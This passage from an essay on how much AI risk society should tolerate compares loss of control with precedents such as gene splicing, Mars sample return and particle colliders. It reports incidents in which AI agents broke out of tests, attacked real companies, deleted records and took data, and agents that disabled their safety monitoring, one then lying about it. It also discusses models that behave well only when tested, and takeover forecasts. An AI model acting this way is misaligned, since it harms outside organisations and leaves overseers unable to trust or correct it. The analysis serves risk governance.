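By then AI had already found flaws in newer schemes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was excellent because engineers were then choosing replacements for the old public-key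 methods. His optimism depended on AI not breaking all the replacements as well.

The next discovery did concern systems in use. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

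Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for an immediate move to the new standards. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, argues against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would therefore leave a cipher's weakness in place and deprive defenders of the warning. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but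 her argument does not depend on that.

This is Huber's substitution premise, applied to foreign laboratories instead of older products. If a rival would find the weakness anyway, the American discovery adds little danger and allows time to repair it. The argument is strong here because the weaknesses already existed and a pause by two companies would not delay anyone else. It would be weaker if the findings leaked or someone stole the models that produced them, since the research would then have led to an earlier attack. The companies say they have tightened security for this reason.

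Goldwasser's appeal to open scrutiny also conflicts with the secrecy she accepts. While the methods remain private, outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. This secrecy may be reasonable for a few months, but the public has to trust the companies and the government in the meantime.

Repair also comes too late to protect secrets that someone has already copied. Chan (2026) reports in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears* that, according to the NSA, adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for *x* years and a system takes *y* years to change its encryption, the data is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for at least *x* + *y* years. A hospital that needs five years to switch, and whose records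 must stay private for 20, depends on the old encryption lasting 25 years.

### Attacks on infrastructure

Official loss figures track frequent harms well but are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary attacks cost a country $20 billion a year, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a $500 billion attack on the power grid. The grid risk adds $5 billion a year to expected losses, but there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would include no such attack. Now suppose that AI raises ordinary losses by a tenth and the yearly chance of a grid attack to 5%. Expected losses rise by $22 billion a year, but in most years only $2 billion of that increase would appear in the official figures.

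Cybercrime has far better records than biological attack, but a regulator who waited for those records to show that AI was dangerous could still wait too long. Leniency about ordinary attacks is justified because society can learn from its mistakes, but this reason applies much less to an attack that might happen only once.

People who accept ordinary losses already treat the largest ones differently. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' dedicated cyberattack policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers can spread the losses from thousands of separate frauds across many customers, but not the losses from a disaster that hits all of them at once. Governments made a similar distinction over encryption. The NSA demanded an immediate change even though nobody had reported losing money through the new weaknesses.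 Fraud that costs billions a year has never prompted such an urgent response.

Critics can answer that governments tolerate the risk to infrastructure too. In March 2023 the EPA told American states to check the cybersecurity of water utilities during routine inspections. Three states and two industry groups sued, a federal appeals court suspended the measure, and the agency withdrew it that October. A government that will not require basic checks at water plants has a weak case for imposing expensive limits on AI to protect those plants.

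This is a good argument for requiring the checks, but weaker evidence that society had settled on tolerating the risk. The plaintiffs objected to the EPA's authority and to the cost, and few attackers then had the skill to exploit a weak plant. If AI gives that skill to many more people, the same neglect will carry a higher risk than before. The Five Eyes statement accordingly asked leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs" in security.

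*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, finance, submarines and cybersecurity. All five combine firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. California's SB 53 likewise singles out catastrophic incidents, though it excludes cyberattacks carried out with meaningful human oversight.

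Today's tolerance for ordinary attacks therefore does not extend to rare, very large ones. It gives critics a sound objection to special limits on models that make scams somewhat easier, unless the same government would put comparable limits on telephones and email. Limits on a model that could help someone shut down a power grid are better compared with what a government would pay to prevent the blackout by other means, such as replacing the grid's old software. Early access for defenders is probably the least burdensome limit on such a model, but delaying wider release only helps if defenders use the time to make repairs, and by November they had repaired about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

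## Whether loss of control has a regulatory precedent

Decades of cybercrime records show how much damage governments tolerate. No such record exists for AI systems that escape their operators, so defenders of strict limits argue that critics have no accepted risk to compare with loss of control. But scientists and officials have several times had to decide whether to allow work that might, in theory, release something nobody could recall. The four closest cases are gene splicing in the 1970s, the release of genetically modified organisms, the return of rock from Mars, and the operation of particle colliders. If these comparisons are fair, the consistency objection applies to loss of control, but it may support stricter rules than the critics want.

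### Gene splicing

By the early 1970s biologists could join genes from one species to the DNA of another and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. They feared that a laboratory strain might acquire a toxin gene, antibiotic resistance or genes from a cancer-causing virus, then infect a laboratory worker and spread.

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore, Brenner and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest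 themselves". The participants agreed that most work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. Precautions would be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved. They judged a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, too risky for existing laboratories.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued its detailed *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* in June 1976. NIH called the hazards speculative and knew of no case in which the technique had created a dangerous organism. It expected most modified bacteria to lose out to natural ones. It calculated that a strain that began as 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its rivals would shrink to one in a million in little more than a week. But NIH held that it had to take account of a possible severe injury, "however low the probability".

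The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from an ordinary bench to a sealed building with airlocks. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. For one class of these bacteria, the guidelines allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to keep the inserted DNA under conditions that imitated the natural environment. These rules limited the chance of escape, but nobody set a limit on the overall probability of harm.

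Scientists made most of these decisions. The committee that drafted the guidelines had 14 members, all scientists, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, approved the final version after public meetings. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research in 1977. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so no national law extended the guidelines to private companies. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a board that included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than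 75 hours of testimony. The board let the research continue, with a few extra restrictions.

NIH soon relaxed the rules. Participants at a 1977 workshop concluded that the usual laboratory strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels and exempted some experiments, and it kept revising the guidelines about every three months. By 1983, Talbot reports, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

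### Modified organisms outdoors

The 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of modified organisms, but farmers were planting modified crops commercially by the mid-1990s. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. The possible harms it lists include allergies, new routes for disease and the transfer of antibiotic resistance to other organisms.

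Under an EU directive, anyone who wants to release a modified organism must first assess the risk and obtain consent from a national authority, which should give it only once satisfied that the release will be safe. The assessor compares the organism with its unmodified parent. The assessor must not dismiss a possible harm because it is unlikely, and must judge how bad each harm would be if it happened before judging how likely it is. Releases should proceed in steps, reducing containment and increasing scale only if the earlier steps went well. Companies must monitor the organism after it goes on sale. The directive requires releases to be safe but does not define safety as a probability.

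By 2001 there was some evidence from the field, but none about effects over several decades. The European Parliament and the national governments adopted the law together, with Italy and France abstaining (European Parliament, 2001). The rules did not loosen the way the NIH guidelines had. In 2015 the EU also allowed member states to ban the growing of modified crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

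The directive grandfathers organisms that breeders make by older methods, including mutagenesis, exempting them because of their "long safety record".

### Rock from Mars

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states that explore space to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, issues guidance on meeting this duty. The European Space Agency (ESA) requires its missions to follow that guidance and applies it through an engineering standard. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) quotes the limit in the standard's 2019 version, under which the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres wide must not exceed one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. A particle 0.01 micrometres wide is smaller than any known virus.

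The number is therefore a requirement in a European standard that ESA adapts to each mission, and no treaty contains it. NASA, ESA's partner in the planned mission, described the more absolute aim of preventing any uncontained, unsterilised Martian material from reaching Earth (NASA, 2022).

The limit dates from the late 1990s, when it covered particles of 0.2 micrometres or more. ESA later asked the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, to review it. In the foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a group of 12 experts kept the probability but cut the particle size, because biologists had since found smaller microbes and the group also wanted to guard against anything like a virus. The group decided that a particle between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometres could be tolerable if nothing better was achievable at reasonable cost, but that anything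 larger was unacceptable under any circumstances.

The group traced "one in a million" to a 1973 notice from American regulators, who used it for a risk of "essentially zero". It found almost no justification for the figure, which had nevertheless become a gold standard. Some regulators use the figure for the chance that a person develops cancer over a lifetime, and others for the chance of dying in a given year.

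Aviation shows how regulators can derive a limit from accident records. European officials knew that there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. They set a target of one in ten million flight-hours for all such failures and divided it among an assumed 100 possible failures, which gives one in a billion for each. The 100 was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from records. The Mars figure has no comparable basis, because nobody has brought a sample back or knows whether Mars has life.

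The limit also applies to the probability of release rather than of harm. Most scientists think a Martian organism would be unlikely to do much damage on Earth, and the European Science Foundation group described the limit as a factor that reduces a risk of unknown size. If a released particle had a one in a thousand chance of doing serious harm (an invented number), the limit would hold the probability of harm to one in a billion.

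The group considered four versions of the precautionary principle. The strictest would ban any activity whose promoters could not show that it posed no appreciable risk, which the group said would cancel the mission. The weakest requires only that uncertainty not prevent regulation, and the group thought neither the public nor politicians would accept a mission on that basis. The third keeps activities below the level at which harm has been seen or predicted, which is impossible without observations. The group chose the fourth, which requires the best available technology, and kept the numerical limit.

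A further review in 2025 found the limit still adequate. Stoll reports that the reviewers called it "a practical convention" and asked for research on whether pandemics have changed what the public considers acceptable. No mission has yet tested the standard.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people worried that the collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or upsetting the stability of empty space. Others feared they might do so by producing a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

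The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger: Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss, Frank Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments. They relied on theory and on cosmic rays, natural particles that have struck the Moon at high energies for billions of years without destroying it. These collisions differ from those in a collider, where the products may be almost at rest, so the argument needed further assumptions. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used similar evidence to put the probability of a strangelet catastrophe below two in 100 million. The collider started in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned its own reviews before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, and no catastrophe followed at either collider.

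In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised Dar and colleagues' suggestion that the bound was reassuring enough on its own. He multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. At $8.75 million per life, the value Righetti used for epidemics, 120 deaths come to about $1 billion, more than the roughly $600 million it cost to build the collider.

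The bound was an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero. But a laboratory that could promise only that its experiment would kill no more than 120 people on average would not normally get permission to run it. Kent argued that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation, the risk of catastrophe could be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if people were very tolerant of risk and gave no weight to future generations. Like the critics, he argued from consistency, but he reached a much stricter limit because the possible loss is so large.

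Kent did not show that the collider was dangerous. In the published version of their review, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on the physics and explicitly declined to say how high a probability would be acceptable. No outside regulator set a limit, so the laboratories in effect decided for themselves. The collider case is therefore good evidence of how small scientists thought they had to show the risk was, but poor evidence of what risk society had agreed to accept.

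### Four features compared

Defenders of strict limits on loss of control point to four features of the hazard. It has no operating record, the harm may spread by itself, people may be unable to undo it, and its cause can respond to countermeasures. The table applies these features to each case as it looked at the time of the decision. The last row covers bounded and strict losses of control.

| | No operating record | Harm spreads by itself | Harm cannot be undone | Cause responds to countermeasures |
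|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Only by evolving |
| Modified organisms, 2001 | Partly | Yes | Possibly | Only by evolving |
| Martian samples | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | At most by evolving |
| Particle colliders, 1999 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Possibly | Often | Yes |

The collider entry for operating record is "partly" because similar collisions had already occurred in nature. Martian samples have a weaker natural precedent. Rocks from Mars occasionally reach Earth as meteorites, but the long journey through space might kill organisms that a sealed container would protect. Nothing in nature resembles an AI system that copies itself, so loss of control has less of a record than either.

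An escaped AI system can spread only to computers powerful enough to run it, much as a microbe can spread only to suitable hosts. The entry for irreversible harm is "often" because people can recover from a bounded loss of control, at great cost, but not from a strict one.

Evolution is the hardest entry to judge. Bacteria respond to countermeasures, and NIH noted in 1976 how quickly resistance to antibiotics had spread over the previous 20 years. But bacteria adapt through chance mutations and exchanges of genes, and only after they have been exposed to the drug. A capable AI system, like a human insider, might anticipate a safeguard, behave well during a test and wait to act until nobody was watching.

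No precedent therefore matches loss of control on every feature. Requiring a perfect match would be unreasonable, since Huber's sweeteners were not identical either. The three biological cases are close on the first three features. The fourth is a poor reason to treat loss of control more leniently, because if officials wanted strict containment for a microbe that could not plan around it, they have at least as much reason to want it for a system that can.

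The fourth feature does make the old methods less reliable. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and the bacteria could not recognise the test and appear weaker than they were. Test results may be less trustworthy for models that can recognise tests, so a developer who applied the NIH test to AI could meet the same numerical limit with much less assurance.

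### What consistency would ask of AI developers

Huber's argument relied on old risks that regulators tolerated because people were used to them. In the precedents closest to loss of control, by contrast, people asked for precautions before any harm had occurred, and in the Mars case they specified a very low probability of release. If these are the right comparisons, consistency would require a strict limit on the risk of loss of control, and a lenient one would need justification.

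Suppose a company applied the Mars limit to each test of an AI agent, so that the agent's chance of escaping the test environment could not exceed one in a million. At 1,000 tests a year, the company should expect at most one escape in 1,000 years. OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of test environments several times in 2026. By that standard, containment at leading companies has been far too weak.

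For most models in use today, critics can fairly reply that those escapes did little damage and that developers know a good deal about what their models can do, whereas nobody knows anything about Martian organisms. The Mars rule is a better precedent for a new system whose abilities are still unknown, particularly while a company is testing it in private. The EU's rules on modified organisms are a better guide to models that companies deliberately release, because they allow release in steps as evidence accumulates.

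The precedents also support the critics on the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove that loss of control was impossible would resemble the strictest version of the precautionary principle, which the European Science Foundation group rejected because it would have stopped the mission. None of the four cases led to a permanent ban on the whole activity. Usually, most of the work went ahead under strong containment and the most dangerous parts were postponed.

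### Cheap rules, relaxed rules and biased rules

Critics also reply that society could be strict in these cases because the precautions were a small burden. A pause of several months delayed some biology experiments, and a safety review took a few physicists' time. Sealed containers make a Mars mission more expensive, but very few people depend on getting the Martian rock quickly. A comparable limit on frontier AI might delay medicines and other products that many people would use.

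The point is sound, but it concerns cost more than consistency. It shows that society did not pay very much for each reduction in these risks, which is only weak support for the claim that it would pay a great deal for the same reduction in the risk from AI. Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, would reject comparing costs where human survival is at stake. Draper wants regulators to reduce significant risks, especially irreversible ones, until they are insignificant, and to settle for the greatest feasible reduction where that standard conflicts too much with liberty. Someone must still decide which risks are insignificant and which reductions are feasible, and feasibility depends partly on cost.

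Gene splicing is a partial exception to the claim that strict rules meant giving up little. Berg and colleagues already expected the technique to transform molecular biology, and by 1983 bacteria were producing human insulin and growth hormone. The guidelines did not prevent this, partly because NIH could revise them quickly. An AI rule that could be revised as quickly would sacrifice fewer benefits than one that needed a new statute for every change.

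Another reply is that regulators relaxed some of these rules once the fears proved exaggerated. NASA also stopped quarantining astronauts after the third Moon landing, and the National Academies' *Mars Sample Return* (1997) warned that pressure might build to loosen the rules for later Mars missions if the first samples proved harmless. On this view, the fears behind the precedents were exaggerated, and fears about AI may be too.

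Gene splicing, modified organisms and colliders all went ahead without causing the feared disaster, but three cases make a short record. Even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which nobody would have accepted, there would have been a 73% chance of getting through all three. Precautions may also have prevented some harm, though they seem to have prevented little in gene splicing, since there is evidence that the usual laboratory strain was harmless.

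The Asilomar participants also planned to relax their rules, since they expected to learn that many hazards were smaller than they feared. This was possible because the bacteria in use in 1978 were essentially the same as those of 1975. Next year's AI models will be more capable than this year's, so a good safety record justifies less loosening. Critics can reasonably worry that regulators would never loosen a strict AI rule. Regulators could respond by stating in advance what evidence would justify a looser rule for a given type of system, as NIH did in part when it tied containment to the source of the DNA and the weakness of the host.

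The most serious reply is that the precedents are themselves examples of new-risk bias. The EU exempts mutagenic crops from the rules it applies to genetically modified ones. The 1976 NIH guidelines generally treated a recombinant organism as potentially more dangerous than its most hazardous component, although there was no evidence that combining DNA created new dangers. The Mars limit looks especially strict compared with the risk from pathogen research. If accidents in pathogen laboratories worldwide had only a 0.01% chance each year of starting an epidemic, the chance over a century would be about 1%, or 10,000 times the limit for releasing a Martian particle that is probably harmless.

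If the rules in all these cases were too strict, following them would repeat the mistake. But a charge of bias still requires an equal older risk that the authorities treated more leniently. Mutagenic crops provide that comparison for genetically modified organisms, and pathogen research may provide one for Martian samples. There is no obvious equivalent for a collider that might have destroyed the Earth, and Kent found its safety case too lenient by the ordinary standards for radiation. Of the outcomes feared in these cases, the collider's is also the closest to a strict loss of control. For that outcome, neither the charge of bias nor precedent gives critics an accepted level of risk to cite in arguing for lenient rules.

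## Whether a tolerance for loss of control can be set

European officials set a limit for Martian particles before anyone had brought one back, and a regulator could set one for loss of control just as easily, because choosing the number doesn't require an operating record. Evidence matters for checking whether a particular model meets the limit and for judging what people would give up by keeping to it.

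### Models that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and it used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

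In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 test from the middle with altered evidence, and the model stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It does not consider the cases a new kind of misalignment, since the models stuck to the exercises their testers had set and did not hide what they had done. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

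OpenAI's list is longer, with 19 cases published by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its written reasoning at the time included a question about whether this was ethical.

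In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His judgment amounts to a tolerance of a sort, based on what the agent did rather than how much harm followed.

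In October OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Both took routine coding instructions as permission to do so, and one then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company as suggesting that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though the company had no satisfying explanation. Companies also use monitoring to count incidents, so when a model disables it, the record shows fewer incidents than occurred.

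### Can incidents give a base rate?

Anthropic published enough detail for outsiders to calculate a rate of incidents, but that rate depends almost entirely on the denominator they choose. Anthropic found the first three cases in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that could have reached the internet. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. It also simulated elements of the incidents and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action.

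| Measured against | Rate of serious misconduct |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in the wide search | 1 in 120 million |
| 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | 1 in 47,000 |
| Simulated repeats, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Simulated repeats, Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |

The top row is closest to what an ordinary user would experience. The bottom rows are more relevant to a company that might again leave a test connected to the internet by mistake, although a simulation may not predict real behaviour. If a regulator asked for the rate of such incidents, an honest company could give any of these figures.

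None of them is the rate of severe loss of control. Engineers in older industries do estimate the frequency of disasters from near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies faults at reactors and calculates, for each, how likely it was to end in damage to the core, given the safeguards that were still working. The same reasoning applied to AI would be:

rate of severe losses = rate of incidents × share of incidents that become severe.

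Suppose the 23 cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have published represent a year's incidents. If one incident in 1,000 became severe, the yearly chance of a severe loss would be about 2.3%. If one in ten million did, the chance would be about one in 430,000. Engineers can calculate the share of incidents that would become severe for a reactor because they know the sequence of pumps and valves that would have to fail next. Nobody has a comparable sequence for an AI system, and the share may rise as models become more capable.

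A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 481 million runs include no severe loss of control, a statistician can be 95% confident that the rate is below about six per billion runs. But at a hypothetical ten billion runs a year, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 60 severe losses of control a year.

Selection affects the numerator too. OpenAI describes its framework for reporting misalignment as voluntary, so the 19 cases are those the company noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic found its fourth case only while gathering transcripts for METR. A rising count could mean that models are getting worse or that companies are looking harder.

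The incidents are better evidence about particular safeguards. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. A developer that had assumed these safeguards would almost always work now has reason to lower its estimate of their reliability. That helps check a tolerance, even though it doesn't give the probability of the final outcome.

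### How far apart the estimates are

Without a record, regulators have to rely on judgement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and the discrepancy shows how much such figures depend on wording.

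In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which skilled forecasters ("superforecasters") and subject experts spent months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The debate did little to close the gap. Both groups also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Their estimates of extinction risk may therefore be too low as well, although an error about mathematics does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

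Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how a single estimate is put together. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the previous ones, starting with a 65% chance that it would be feasible to build the relevant systems by 2070. The others were:

- 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them
- 40% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that looked attractive
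- 65% that some deployed systems would seek power in damaging ways
- 40% that this would grow until humanity was permanently disempowered
- 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith multiplies a series of probabilities to get an overall risk estimate of about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result to 12%, and few people could defend any of those inputs to within ten points. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

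In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without giving a date. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His concern was that training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to game the grading. Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation around 2050, assuming it happened this century. The respondents answered in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

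These estimates are easier to compare with a tolerance as yearly rates. Spread evenly over the period to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about one in 20,000 a year and the experts' about one in 2,600. If Christiano's "high" meant 20% over three years, which is only one possible interpretation, his warning would come to about 7% a year, more than 1,000 times the superforecasters' rate.

The disagreement is enormous, but it matters less if we apply the British nuclear limits. Extinction kills everybody, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The experts' figure is almost four times the upper limit of one in 10,000. The superforecasters' figure is about half that limit, but still high enough that an operator would have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under all these estimates, the ordinary standard requires further precautions,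 and the disagreement affects only whether it also requires a halt.

This comparison favors AI because the British limits concern single deaths, and society usually demands stricter limits for disasters that kill many people at once. But it is also unfair to AI, since it compares the risk from a whole technology with a limit for one plant. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that forecasters can estimate an unprecedented event at all, would reject the estimates it uses.

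### What companies have written down

The companies that build the models have more information than anyone else, but hardly any have published a tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. None combined a severity with a probability or described a process for choosing a tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable.

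The scores were worse for loss of control. The median company in the review scored 6% on measures to show that a possibly misaligned model is safe. Google DeepMind set no criteria for accepting misalignment risk because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added levels for spotting less extreme risks sooner, which should give earlier warning but are not in themselves a tolerance.

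In 2025, xAI's framework had a threshold for misuse but, according to Stelling and colleagues, no tolerance for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, did list a loss-of-control threshold for xAI in its own comparison of the 2025 frameworks. Both descriptions are understandable, because the December version set a limit on dishonesty, under which xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025).

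That figure is hardly a tolerance for loss of control. A model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would pass, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI had not linked the figure to any threat scenario or safeguard. Even a fully honest system might act recklessly, as Opus 4.7 arguably did when it openly reasoned that its target was a real company and then attacked it.

In June xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that contains no such figure. In the new framework, xAI promises to apply acceptance criteria and safety margins to every major risk, but it publishes no criterion for loss of control and says the probabilities of particular scenarios are difficult to predict. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

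OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes three tiers of capability relevant to loss of control. In the highest, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it cannot reliably rule out that it is evading their control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from those that concern AI improving itself. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its account of how it decides this does not state an acceptable probability.

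*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in 100 and another one in a million. It is honest to give the estimate in words when so little can be measured, but an outsider could never use those words to show that the company had exceeded its own limit.

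Koessler and colleagues suggest an approach that avoids some of these problems. Companies would set a tolerance for harm and use it to choose their capability thresholds, then base day-to-day decisions mainly on capabilities, which they can test. They would still have to use the tolerance to explain why they had put each threshold where they had. A regulator could also limit the rate of conduct that is frequent enough to count, such as unauthorised access to outside systems per million test runs. Both kinds of limit would be weaker if models behaved well only when they recognised a test.

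### What people would risk for growth

A tolerance of zero would be easy to state, but it would mean forgoing everything that advanced AI might provide. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for growth. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g* but carries a yearly probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, keep the wealth it has gained and face no further risk.

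Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds *g* to consumption and puts at risk a life worth *v*, so it is worth continuing as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*.

Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.06, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them relative to survival, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

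How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter called *γ*.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the last doubling (*γ* = 1) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Half as much (*γ* = 2) | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
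| A quarter as much (*γ* = 3) | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The same growth and the same danger therefore justify a one-in-three or a one-in-50 gamble with human survival, depending on *γ*, which nobody can observe directly. With *γ* at 2, even unlimited wealth would be worth a one-off risk of no more than one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay where it is, because having more adds little to the wellbeing of people who already have most of what they want.

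This result changes if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose that people now have a 1% chance of dying each year, that AI would halve it, and that they value each future year 1% less than the one before. If only length of life matters, and not consumption, they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. If they also did not discount the future, they should accept up to 50%, because AI would double their expected remaining years. For this reason, Jones finds that people should take much bigger risks if AI cuts mortality, even when extra consumption means little to them.

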